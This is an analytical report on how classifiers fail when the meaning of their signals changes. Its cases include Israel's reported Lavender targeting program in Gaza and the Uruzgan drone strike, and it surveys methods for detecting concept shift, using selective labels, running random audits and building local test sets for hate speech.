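Unlike the Danish and Swedish programs, which selected people for investigation, an Israeli military program called Lavender reportedly selected people for airstrikes. Abraham (2024) described the program in *‘Lavender’*, an article in the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call, based on accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said the program used surveillance data to rate almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The military denies using any system that predicts whether a person is a terrorist.

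If the officers are right, the training and deployment regions were both Gaza, but the war had changed how people there used their phones, where they lived and whom they needed to contact.

### Three accounts of the same program

The officers said that after the Hamas-led attack on Israel of October 7, 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever their rank. Analysts had previously gathered evidence by hand against a few dozen senior figures, but they could not do this for tens of thousands of junior members. Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for the same characteristics in the rest of the population. At its peak it marked 37,000 people.

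*Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (The Guardian, 2024) describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of operatives the army may attack. Human Rights Watch had no access to the program and inferred how it probably works from press reports, a lecture and a book by two Israeli officers, and interviews.

| | Officers quoted by Abraham | Human Rights Watch | Israeli military |
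|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Rates people as likely militants | Probably the same, by machine learning | Helps analysts cross-check intelligence |
| Who checks a target | An officer, often for about 20 seconds and only to confirm that the target is male | Could not establish this | An analyst, who must examine each target independently |
| Main weakness of the account | Unnamed witnesses | No access to the program | No published data |

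The military's and the officers' accounts of human checking can both be true, because the military describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. An army can require an independent examination that some of its officers spend only 20 seconds on.

The military's denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to accept. In February 2023, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, gave a lecture about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which rated people by their resemblance to known militants. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or based on the same technology. But the lecturer also said that people make the final decisions, and the military still maintains this.

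A documentary revived the dispute in September 2026. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) say they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) replied that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served. That is a fair objection to the 2024 article too. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense institute RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the military opens its systems to them.

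According to Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, the military also objected that the interviewees mostly knew only the first stages of planning a strike, which deal with intelligence. This objection matters for claims about who approved a strike and how many civilian deaths were acceptable, but much less for claims about Lavender, because identifying suspects is one of those first stages.

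### Learning from a list of known militants

The tool in the lecture used *positive unlabeled learning*. Its training data contained a list of people whom the army considered militants and a much larger number of people about whom nobody had established anything. There were no confirmed civilians to learn from. If everyone on the list really is a militant, the probability that a person with features x is on it is

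P(listed | x) = P(listed | militant, x) × P(militant | x)

A program can use the data to estimate the probability that a person with certain phone use and contacts is a militant the army already knows about. The army wants the probability that the person is a militant, whether known or not. The two probabilities rank people in the same order only if the army was equally likely to know about every kind of militant.

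The list of known militants in Gaza probably did not represent the junior militants the army wanted Lavender to find. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that Israel hadn't routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and did not know who they were. The list would then have contained mostly the more prominent militants, and a commander's phone habits may be a poor guide to those of a young man who guards a street. This problem existed before anyone in Gaza had to move.

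### Who counted as an operative

The formula also assumes that the list contains no civilians. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the list did contain civilians. The source said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, such as civil defense workers (Gaza's rescue and fire crews).

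Such labels do damage beyond the few dozen rescuers on the list, because the program generalizes from them. A rescuer might call many different people just after an explosion and keep in touch with police and hospital staff. If the program learns from the list that this pattern is typical of a militant, it also gives a higher score to an ambulance driver or an electrician who has the same pattern but has never worked for the ministry. The source himself said that the choice brought in many people with "a civilian communication profile".

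Lowering the cutoff had a similar effect. B. said the number of people Lavender marked kept changing because it depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the army set the bar low, Lavender marked police officers and civil defense staff, who B. thought helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers.

More accurate data would not settle who belongs on the list. Another source asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or who left years ago, is an operative. Under the legal test in the military's statement, a person must be a member of an organized armed group or directly participate in hostilities. A rescue worker does not meet that test merely by drawing a salary from a Hamas-run ministry. Human Rights Watch notes that in the West Bank the military has banned Palestinian human rights organizations as "terrorist groups", and warns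 that a program trained on similarly broad definitions would reproduce them. It doesn't claim to know that Lavender's developers used such definitions.

### Changing phones and addresses

Nobody outside the military knows Lavender's full list of features. The ones that press reports usually mention come from *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book that Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, published under a pen name. Sariel describes a "target machine" much like Lavender but doesn't mention Lavender by name. His examples of features that could raise a person's score include changing phones every few months, moving often and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

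In peacetime, replacing phones and sleeping in different places are reasonable clues to militancy, because a person who expects surveillance has a motive to do both and most other people don't. But on October 13, 2023, the Israeli military ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave within 24 hours. Many people later had no home to return to. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites UN satellite analysis showing that the war had damaged or destroyed about 78% of all structures in the territory by July 2025.

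These invented figures show what such an upheaval could do to the two signs:

| | Militants | Other adults | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New phone, before the war | 60% | 5% | 12 |
| New phone, during the war | 80% | 60% | 1.3 |
| New address, before the war | 30% | 5% | 6 |
| New address, during the war | 40% | 80% | 0.5 |

In the example, a new phone becomes weaker evidence of militancy, and a new address becomes evidence against it. The result for addresses depends on my assumption that fighters moved less than civilians. That is plausible if many fighters stayed to fight in places that others had fled, but I know of no data on it.

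A useless feature may do limited harm to a ranking if it affects everyone equally. If everybody in Gaza had changed phones, every score would have risen but the ranking would have stayed the same, so an army that marked a fixed number of people would have marked the same ones. But families from the north had to move before many families in the south did, so a program that still treated moving as suspicious would have ranked northerners higher for obeying the army's evacuation order.

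### Shared phones and group chats

Sharing a phone can cause a different error, in which accurate data is attributed to the wrong person. Lenders and welfare offices can make the same mistake when someone borrows a phone. In Gaza, a man who takes over an operative's phone inherits its record of calls and contacts. B. said targets often gave their phones to a son, an older brother or "just a random man", who would then die in the strike. According to B., this caused most of Lavender's mistakes. Another source said people in Gaza change phones all the time during war, lose them, or give them to a friend or wife.

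A second program, which the officers called "Where's Daddy?", made this more dangerous. They said it alerted them when a marked person entered the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a phone-tracking tool with this function but could not confirm other technical details. The organization considers phone location too inaccurate to establish that a particular person is in a particular place.

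Group chats raise a problem of size. Suppose that 1% of phone users are known militants and that people join groups at random. The chance that a group of n other people contains at least one known militant is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is 18% for a family group of 20 and 87% for a group of 200. People who have lost their homes have good reasons to join large groups, for example to find out where a truck is handing out water or which road is open, and they seldom know most of the other members. The percentages are only illustrative because real groups don't form at random. Still, a shared group chat is weaker evidence about a person the larger the group is and the more urgently people need it.

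The military also used phones as a sign that civilians were present. Before the ground invasion, journalists saw a control room where a map divided Gaza into 620 blocks, colored by how much of the population had left. The system tracked more than a million phones. A phone that disappeared from a northern block could mean that its owner had gone south. But Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, and the territory's only power station had run out of fuel, so many of the missing phones may have been dead. Human Rights Watch warns that commanders could have concluded that an area was nearly empty when it was not. That mistake would endanger everyone who had stayed, even if none of them was suspected of militancy.

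### What 37,000 people and 10% error imply

About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people selected by Lavender. They found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved sweeping use of the program. An error rate of 10% among 37,000 people would mean that 3,700 were wrongly marked. This figure does not estimate how many people died by mistake, because the army did not strike everyone on the list and denies that it was a list of targets.

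Checking a random sample is a sound way to start, and a better check than any Denmark's welfare agency has published. Sampling error matters little. With a sample of 300, the true error rate would probably lie between about 7% and 13%, or 2,400 to 5,000 people. The larger doubts are about what the staff counted as correct.

The article is inconsistent about what the 90% measures. It describes the figure as accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", but later says that the other 10% were not members of its military wing. Those are different tests, since Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and clerks. Suppose the staff approved 270 of 300 people, and 30 of the 270 were police or rescue workers. Then only 240 were fighters, the error rate was 20%, and the same rate across the full list would mean 7,400 errors.

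It is also unclear what evidence the staff used. If they looked at the same phone records as Lavender, a man carrying an operative's old phone would have looked like an operative to them as well. They may instead have confirmed that a name belonged to a militant without confirming who now had the phone. In that case, if 90% of the names were right and one in ten of those militants had given the phone away, the army would have been following the right man in only 81% of cases.

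The sample covered only people whom Lavender had selected, so it could measure precision but not recall. The reports also do not give separate error rates for displaced people or for men of different ages.

### Would the rate have lasted?

The staff drew their sample early in the war. Some people had already fled, but months of further displacement followed. The error rate could have climbed steeply even if each civilian's chance of being wrongly marked stayed small. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so 3,700 wrongly marked people are roughly 1 in 600 of those who were not militants. If the war had raised that to 1 in 200 and Lavender had found the same number of real militants, the error rate would have risen from 10% to 25%.

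The army also changed the cutoff. B. said that on days without enough targets it "attacked at a lower threshold", under pressure from superiors who shouted for more. People just below the old cutoff have lower scores, so a larger share of them should be civilians. If the sample came from a list of 20,000 with 10% errors, and the army later added 17,000 people with 40% errors, the full list of 37,000 would contain 8,800 errors, or 24%. The reports don't specify which cutoff was used for the sample, so multiplying 37,000 by 10% may combine the error rate from one list with the length of another.

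One easy way for the army to notice such a change would have been to count the women whom officers rejected each week. The officers assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake, because the military wings have no women in their ranks, so the count would have given a rough running measure of error. If women made up 5% of the list and mistakes fell equally on both sexes, about another 5% would have been civilian men, whom the check on sex could not catch. Nobody has reported whether the army kept such a count.

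Lavender's errors accounted for only a small part of the danger to people living in a targeted house. One officer gave the example of a home with one operative and ten civilians. If a strike kills everyone inside, ten civilians die when the identification is right and eleven when it is wrong. At a 10% error rate the average is 10.1, so an error-free Lavender would have prevented an average of 0.1 civilian deaths per strike. Two sources told Abraham that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. The military denies that its directives ever automatically authorized a fixed number.

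### Human observers in Uruzgan

Some officers defended the program. B. trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and said everyone there had lost people on October 7. Another argued that in war there was no time to build a case against every junior militant, so the army had to accept a margin of error.

An earlier case from Afghanistan supports B.'s point about human judgment. In February 2010, a US drone crew in Nevada spent hours watching three vehicles drive through Uruzgan province before they were attacked. The passengers were civilians who had banded together for a dangerous journey. David Cloud (2011), in *Anatomy of an Afghan war tragedy*, reconstructed the attack for the Los Angeles Times from radio transcripts and other records. When the travelers stopped at dawn and prayed, the crew's camera operator said, "Praying? I mean, seriously,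 that's what they do," and took it as confirmation that they were a Taliban force.

Taliban fighters pray at dawn, but so do many other Afghans, which means the sign had a likelihood ratio close to 1. American helicopters later fired on the convoy, killing 15 or 16 men by the US count. Village elders counted 23 dead, including two small boys.

The crew, not a learned system, made this error. They saw the prayer clearly and knew what it was, but considered only how well it fitted the Taliban, not how well it fitted everyone else. The military's investigation, led by Major General Timothy McHale, found that the crew had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. Video analysts in Florida had reported seeing children, but the crew disputed this.

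The investigators could establish this because the crew had argued about the convoy aloud on a recorded channel. A score of 87 out of 100 includes no record of the reasoning behind it, and the officers in Gaza said that nobody required them to find out why Lavender had marked a person. A program also applies any mistaken inference to everyone it scores, whereas a drone crew's prejudice affects only the people under its camera.

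Neither difference proves that soldiers would have chosen more accurately in October 2023. To test B.'s claim, the army would have to give analysts and Lavender the same cases and check both sets of results against evidence that neither had used. The military has published no such comparison. The Jerusalem Post cites a report that senior Israeli officers disagreed over whether such tools' recommendations received enough scrutiny.

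## Finding a change of meaning in the data

An organization that uses a classifier in a new region always has the inputs it processes there, such as posts, benefit claims or phone records. It has local labels only if somebody has judged a sample of cases or waited for their outcomes. The organization can tell from the inputs alone that a region is unusual, but it needs labels to tell whether a sign means something different there.

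### Why monitoring the inputs is not enough

Companies usually monitor a model by looking for *drift*, which is a change in its inputs or scores. Such monitoring cannot reveal a pure concept shift, in which P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a short proof. Let T(X) be anything that a program can calculate from the inputs, such as the count of a phrase or an average score. Its distribution depends only on P(X):

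If P_A(X) = P_B(X), then P_A(T(X)) = P_B(T(X))

T does not depend on the labels, so they could all change without affecting it. A more sophisticated monitor would not help, because its output also depends only on X. If the posts in regions A and B of the earlier example are otherwise alike, no program can tell from the posts alone that the phrase is a good sign of harm in one region and a poor one in the other.

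Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested this limit with a monitor of their own. It briefly retrains part of a model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch of cases while still getting a set of known cases right. If this is easy, the new batch is probably unfamiliar. The researchers changed either the mix of outcomes in the batch or only the labels, leaving the inputs as they were. The table shows the monitor's AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, for three of the ten datasets:

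| | No change | Different mix of outcomes | Labels swapped | Loss of accuracy after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US incomes | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 65 points |
| Credit defaults | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 67 points |
| Forest types | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 87 points |

On nine of the ten datasets, the monitor's score stayed within 0.03 of its score for no change when the labels were swapped, even though the model's accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. The forest data was the exception only because the researchers' sampling had also slightly altered the inputs. The monitor usually detected the different mix of outcomes, although it barely affected accuracy. In another test, the monitor raised an alarm every time on two datasets where the shift was harmless.

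Fraud detection has the same weakness. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) introduced artificial drift into about 590,000 payment transactions. A combination of indicators detected covariate shift, a change in the transactions' features, in every monitoring period. It never detected pure concept shift, in which the features stay the same but their relationship to fraud changes. Fraudsters benefit from causing this second kind of shift by changing their methods while keeping their transactions ordinary-looking.

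Some companies estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence, but this also fails because the model calculates its confidence from the inputs.

Pure concept shifts, in which only the meaning changes, may be rare outside experiments, since regions usually differ in their inputs too. A drift alarm may therefore coincide with a change of meaning without measuring it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that drift measures correlate only weakly with losses in performance.

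### Comparing how a model uses its features

A more informative check without labels compares how the model arrives at its predictions in each region. A *feature attribution* divides a prediction among the features that produced it. One common kind, the Shapley value S_j, averages how much feature j changes the prediction when a program adds it to different combinations of the other features. The values add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one:

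S_1(x) + … + S_p(x) = f(x) − E[f(X)]

In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) calculate these values for cases from the training region and the new region, then train a second classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier's AUROC is about 0.5, the original model uses its features in much the same way in both regions.

Comparing attributions can reveal differences that simple counts miss. In one test, researchers raised the correlation between two features from 0 to 0.2 without changing the distribution of either one. Testing each feature separately found no change, but the attributions clearly differed. The method also ignores changes in features that the model doesn't use, whereas ordinary drift monitoring would raise false alarms about them.

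In the main geographic test, which used US census data, the researchers trained models on people in California in 2014 and applied them to each state and Puerto Rico in 2018. Mougan Navarro (2025) reports the fullest results in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*. When the models predicted income, the attributions for California in 2018 were closest to those from 2014, and Puerto Rico's were the most different, mainly because of place of birth. Puerto Rico also stood out when the models predicted who had a job or who had moved house, and citizenship was among the main reasons.

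For predicting long commutes, the 2023 paper reports the largest difference in Puerto Rico, but Mougan Navarro's thesis reports it in Kansas.

Citizenship matters here probably because the census puts people born in Puerto Rico, who are US citizens, in a separate category from people born in the 50 states. That category is rare in California but covers most people in Puerto Rico. The test therefore detected that many of the Puerto Rican cases were of a kind rare in the California model's training data. It could not detect whether the model's predictions were wrong, because it used no Puerto Rican outcomes.

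Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that attributions can't reveal a change that affects only the labels, because an attribution depends on the model and the inputs. Attributions are more useful when local labels are available. Mougan Navarro created two sets of artificial data with identical inputs. The outcome was X₁² × X₂ in one set and X₁ × X₂² in the other. The inputs, outcomes and predictions had the same distributions in both sets, so comparing any of these distributions showed no difference. But when he trained a separate model on each set, the attributions differed.

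### Sensitivity across three or more regions

With data from several regions, a developer can also check whether a model is equally sensitive to a feature in all of them. Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, propose this as a way to separate causal features, which directly influence the outcome, from spurious ones, which merely accompany it. They take each case from region e, replace feature j with a value drawn from a reference region r, and measure how far the prediction moves on average:

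C_j(e) = E|f(x with feature j replaced) − f(x)|

The *normalised sensitivity ratio* is the variance of this quantity across the regions other than r, divided by its squared mean:

NSR_j = Var[C_j(e)] / (E[C_j(e)])²

The method assumes that causal features have the same distribution everywhere, while spurious ones shift from place to place. A causal feature should then have a ratio of zero, and a spurious one a positive ratio. The researchers prove this for a simple linear model and also list the conditions under which it fails:

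| Condition | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|
| Only two regions | Always zero |
| All regions differ from the reference by the same amount | Always zero |
| The shift is small compared with ordinary variation | Shrinks with the fourth power of the shift |
| The feature mixes causal and spurious signal | Shrinks with roughly the fourth power of the spurious share |
| A causal feature is more common in some regions | Positive, so the feature looks spurious |

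The weakness on mixed features is serious for the proxies in this report because many real signs, such as a new phone in wartime Gaza, are partly causal and partly spurious. If a feature is half causal and half spurious, its ratio is only 1/16 of what it would be if the feature were purely spurious.

The method separated the two kinds of features perfectly on artificial data that met its conditions. The results on real data are much weaker. For predicting bicycle rentals, 75% of the features that the best versions ranked in their top seven were causal. A random ranking would have averaged 67%, because 8 of the 12 features were causal. On data about wine quality, the best version reached 57%, against 55% for a random ranking.

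The method also assumes that causal features affect the outcome in the same way everywhere, and the ratio uses no labels. In regions A, B and C, the phrase is equally common, so a model that relied only on the phrase would have a ratio of zero, and the phrase would pass as causal. If region C were replaced with the earlier region where the phrase was twice as common but its precision was still 45%, the ratio would be positive. The method would then treat the phrase as spurious because of a region where its precision hadn't changed.

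### Comparing associations with local labels

Once an organization has local labels, it can compare how strongly each feature is associated with harm in the two regions. Rahman's measure does this for one feature at a time. A smaller value in the second region means that the feature is a weaker sign of harm there, and a change from positive to negative means that the association has reversed.

Comparing features one at a time can lead analysts to conclude that the wrong feature changed meaning. Suppose people who use a harmful phrase usually add a certain emoji. If the phrase becomes harmless, the emoji's association with harm will also fall, even though the emoji means what it always did.

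Lyu and colleagues avoid this by adjusting all the features together. Their method, SGShift, keeps the model from the training region and adds the smallest correction that makes it fit the local labels. If h(x) is the original model's prediction, expressed as log-odds, the corrected prediction is

h(x) + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + … + δ_p x_p

The program chooses the corrections δ that minimize

average error on the local labels + λ(|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_p|)

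The second term penalizes every correction, so features that don't need one mostly get a δ of zero. The features with a nonzero δ are the ones whose relationship to the outcome seems to have changed. A larger λ leaves fewer of them.

For posts with the phrase, the log-odds of harm are ln(80/98) = −0.2 in region A and ln(7/171) = −3.2 in region B, so the model needs a correction of −3.0 for region B. For posts without it, the correction is only about +0.5. Almost all of the adjustment is therefore for the phrase.

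To test whether SGShift finds the right features, the researchers changed the relationship between chosen features and the outcome in three sets of hospital data. When they did this for only a few features, the best version of SGShift separated changed from unchanged features with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.99, compared with 0.64 to 0.83 for three other methods. That version adds an artificial copy of each feature, and the copies have no real connection to the outcome. If the program selects a copy as readily as the original, the original's correction is probably noise.

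The method needs fairly few local labels. In the hospital cost data, 100 labeled cases were enough to find more than half of the changed features, and 500 to find over 85%, while wrongly selecting 5% of the unchanged ones.

Lyu's team also examined natural differences between US states and found 87 cases where an income model did worse in another state than in its own. In all 87, a correction using fewer than half of the features recovered the lost performance, and in many cases fewer than 5% were enough. On the hospital data, reweighting the training cases to match the new inputs recovered at most 15% of the lost performance, so a different mix of people was not the main cause there.

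A selected feature is a clue to what changed but doesn't establish the cause. The researchers note that SGShift finds differences in prediction, and that a small correction may be enough even if the real change was more complicated.

Errors in the data can also look like a change of meaning. Leest and colleagues describe a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave, partly from how much they listen. If the system can't match some users to their listening records, it may record their activity as zero. Many of these people are still listening and will stay, so zero activity becomes a weaker sign of leaving even though nobody has changed their behavior. An organization should rule out errors in its records, such as badly transcribed interviews, before it concludes that a local custom explains the difference.

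### How many local labels are enough

A platform can detect a large change of meaning with very few labels. Suppose it picks 50 flagged posts at random from a new region and asks local people whether each one is harmful. About 22 should be harmful if the phrase means what it does in region A, but only about 2 if it means what it does in region B.

The platform could conclude that the meaning had changed if 10 or fewer posts in the sample were harmful. If the true rate were 45%, the platform would reach this conclusion wrongly in about one of every 5,000 samples. If the true rate were 4%, a sample would almost never contain more than 10 harmful posts. The sample has to be random because some kinds of posts, such as those that users appeal, are probably harmless more often than the rest.

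Telling region B from region C is much harder, because the sign is poor in both. Among 50 flagged posts, about 2 would be harmful in region B and 0.6 in region C. A sample with no harmful posts at all would occur 57% of the time in region C but also 13% of the time in region B. The table shows roughly how many flagged posts the platform needs to label if it accepts a 5% chance of error in either direction:

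| Question | Rates to tell apart | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Is the region like A or like B? | 45% and 4% | 12 |
| Is it like B or like C? | 3.9% and 1.1% | 300 |
| Is a flagged post in B more likely to be harmful than a random post? | 3.9% and 2% | 800 |
| Is a flagged post in C less likely to be harmful than a random post? | 1.1% and 2% | 2,100 |

The last two rows assume the platform already knows that 2% of all posts are harmful. The example has 178 flagged posts, so the platform would have to collect posts over a longer period to get even 300 labels.

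Labeling mistakes make the small differences even harder to detect. If local judges wrongly called 5% of harmless posts harmful, the measured rates would be 8.7% in region B and 6.1% in region C, and telling them apart would take about 1,000 labels instead of 300. The same mistakes would hardly affect the comparison with region A.

The platform can stop flagging the phrase without distinguishing region B from region C, because at least 96% of the accusations are false in both. The difference matters if the platform keeps the phrase as one of several signs, since in region C the phrase should slightly lower a post's score.

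Once some cases are labeled, unlabeled cases can help detect a change of meaning. In simulations for *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026), adding predictions for unlabeled cases to a labeled sample made a test considerably more likely to detect concept shift.

Labels based on outcomes may take much longer to obtain than judgments of posts. According to Solozobov, financial institutions can take six months or more to confirm a possible problem after noticing it. A fraud model could wrongly flag people throughout that time.

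### When only flagged cases have labels

Many organizations already have local labels, but only for the cases their system selected. A welfare office knows the outcome of the claims it investigated, and a platform knows its reviewers' verdicts on the posts they saw. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of courts, which can only find out whether a defendant would fail to appear for trial if a judge releases them.

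*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses the recorded label as

Y = Z × Y*

where Y* is the truth and Z is 1 if somebody observed it and 0 otherwise. Under this formula, a harmful post that nobody checked has the same record as a harmless one.

Suppose that reviewers in region B check only the 178 posts with the phrase. They find the 7 harmful ones and correctly measure a precision of 4%. But they never see the other 193 harmful posts, and if the platform treats unchecked posts as harmless, its records will show only 7 harmful posts, all of which contain the phrase. The same thing happens in region C:

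| | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful posts on record | 7 | 2 |
| True likelihood ratio of the phrase | 2.0 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood ratio according to the records | 58 | 57 |

In these records, the phrase appears to be a stronger sign of harm in both regions than it really was in region A, where the true ratio was 40. A program that learned from them would keep treating the phrase as a sign of harm, even in region C, where it is evidence against harm. SGShift would have the same problem if its local labels came from such records.

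Leaving out the unchecked posts avoids these false labels, but then the data has no posts without the phrase for comparison. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that many statistical corrections require every person to have some chance of being in the labeled data. If an office never investigates a certain kind of household, it has no labels to check its assumptions about those households.

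### Random audits and their cost

The most reliable cure is to check some cases at random, whatever the system predicted, as Sweden's social insurance agency did.

A random audit can check some groups of posts more heavily than others. The platform could check all 178 flagged posts and a random 5% of the other 9,822, or 491 posts. In region B it would find the 7 harmful posts among those it had flagged and about 10 among the rest. Each of those 10 stands for 20 harmful posts, so the estimated total is 7 + 10 × 20 = 207, close to the true 200. By this estimate, the phrase catches only about 3% of the harmful posts. Chance could easily put the estimate anywhere between 2% and 7%, but even 7% would show that the rule misses nearly all the harmful posts.

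The weighting is essential. In region A, the same audit would find 80 harmful posts among the flagged ones and about 6 among the rest, or 86 out of 669. Without weights, the platform would conclude that 13% of all posts were harmful, when the true figure is 2%. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves more generally that simple averages can mislead when the choice of cases to audit depends on a score.

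In region B, finding about 10 harmful posts takes 491 extra checks. A smaller audit may find too few to be useful. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which deals with AI-labeled records, describes a 400-record pilot that found only four missed cases and was inconclusive. The paper recommends having a person read every record that the AI flagged or found ambiguous, every record that conflicts with other data, and a random sample of the rest.

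Random audits are far better at measuring errors than at preventing them. According to *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026), guaranteeing an error rate of at most α through random checks alone requires checking a share of 1 − α of all decisions, or 95% of them for an error rate of at most 5%. Estimating the error rate takes only a few hundred checks, even if the system makes millions of decisions.

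The burden on the people being checked depends on what the check requires. A reviewer can read a harmless post without its author noticing, but a random welfare investigation may require an innocent family to hand over bank statements. An agency can reduce this burden by starting with records it already holds and contacting people only if something remains unclear.

An agency can't get some labels even if it is willing to pay for them. For example, a court can't release defendants at random to see who comes back. One substitute is to rely on experts where they consistently agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested this in simulations of a child-abuse hotline whose staff learn the outcomes only of calls they decide to investigate. Combining outcomes with consistent expert decisions gave the best predictions in every scenario except the one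 that represented the method's known weakness. But experts can agree for a bad reason, as Facebook's four Burmese reviewers did about "ta-yote".

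## Testing a system with people who know the place

A test set written with local people can reveal many of a system's errors before launch, while an audit of real cases has to wait until an organization is using the system in the new region. The test set can also include harmful uses that are too rare to turn up in a random sample. The hard part is choosing whose judgment should decide the right answers.

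### Collecting the words and writing the sentences

An organization can begin by asking people who know the region which signs of harm outsiders miss there and which harmless things they mistake for harm. Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026), in *SEAHateCheck*, did this for hate speech in Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. Local experts in sociology and linguistics used each country's laws to suggest which groups the test should cover. The lists for the Philippines and Vietnam include people living with HIV, for example, and only Thailand's includes vulnerable workers. Experts also named 10 to 15 common slurs for each language.

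The researchers translated 655 sentence templates into each language from an English test suite called HateCheck, then inserted these groups and slurs. Some templates are threats or insults. Others use similar words harmlessly, for example to quote a hateful remark and condemn it, and language models did worst on those. Three native speakers judged each of 16,415 sentences, and the team kept the 13,579 that all three found natural and labeled the way the researchers intended.

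Requiring unanimity makes the answers reliable, but it also removes the disputed sentences, where local meanings are most likely to matter. Starting from English templates can also leave out local problems. HateCheck includes a test for harmless words that look like slurs, but Ng and colleagues dropped it because the languages they studied had no such words. In Burmese, it would have been one of the most useful tests because it would have caught the confusion between "kalar" and the word for chair.

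The team also had a language model write more sentences, which was cheaper. Native speakers approved 72% of a sample. The Indonesian sentences averaged only 0.47 out of 1 for testing what they were meant to test, so local people still need to check them.

### A test sheet for white flowers

An invented example shows how matched sentences work. Developers trained a content filter in the North, where people give white flowers only at funerals, so promising them to a living person is a death threat. In the South, people give white flowers as congratulations, and mourners bring yellow ones. The filter has learned the northern meaning and has no data on where a post comes from.

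| Sentence | Label in the North | Label in the South | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "White flowers are on their way to your house." | Harmful | Harmless | Flags it |
| "Yellow flowers are on their way to your house." | Harmless | Harmful | Ignores it |
| "The judge will get white flowers for this verdict." | Harmful | Harmless | Flags it |
| "The judge will get yellow flowers for this verdict." | Harmless | Harmful | Ignores it |
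| "Nobody should threaten a judge with white flowers." | Harmless | Harmless | Flags it |
| "Nobody should threaten a judge with yellow flowers." | Harmless | Harmless | Ignores it |
| "Where can I buy white flowers?" | Harmless | Harmless | Ignores it |
| "Where can I buy yellow flowers?" | Harmless | Harmless | Ignores it |

Within each pair of rows only the color changes, and within each row only the region changes. The results are:

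| | North | South | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Specificity | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| Sentences flagged | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The combined figures don't describe either region. The filter gets the fifth sentence wrong in both regions, so a change of meaning doesn't explain that error. The first four sentences need opposite answers in the two regions, so no filter that sees only the text can get them right in both. The test includes the harmless sentences to catch a filter that flags every mention of flowers.

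A real test needs far more sentences, with roughly 100 harmful ones per region to estimate recall to within about 10 percentage points. Their wording should vary, because a filter that fails on one sentence will probably fail on others built from the same template. Even then, the test can't estimate precision in real use, because the people who wrote it chose how many of the sentences are harmful.

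### Who counts as local

The sheet gives one label per region, but people within a region such as the South don't all agree. A country is only a rough substitute for a community, and the gesture dataset was even less precise because it accepted raters from neighboring countries. The people a remark targets may also judge it differently from others who live in the same place.

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) measured this difference in the United States. Three members of the group concerned and three outsiders rated each of 6,822 machine-written posts about eight groups, such as Muslims and women. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders saw more harm than members did in posts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women, but they more often missed harm that Asian raters saw in posts about Asians. Some of the disagreement is chance, because each side had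 only three raters per post and the raters agreed only moderately overall. Still, the pattern is a reason not to assume that the targeted group is always more sensitive.

Members of a group also disagree with each other. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to judge posts containing a slur that some members of their own community have reclaimed as a friendly word. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.06 and 0.21 depending on the slur, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample was small and came from networks of AI researchers, so the figures may not apply to other people. But if even such a narrow group disagrees this much, one or two representatives can't speak for a whole community.

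Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, recommend recruiting raters from targeted groups but warn that reading slurs and threats against one's own community for hours is harmful. They ask for fair pay, clear warnings, mental health support and a free choice to take part.

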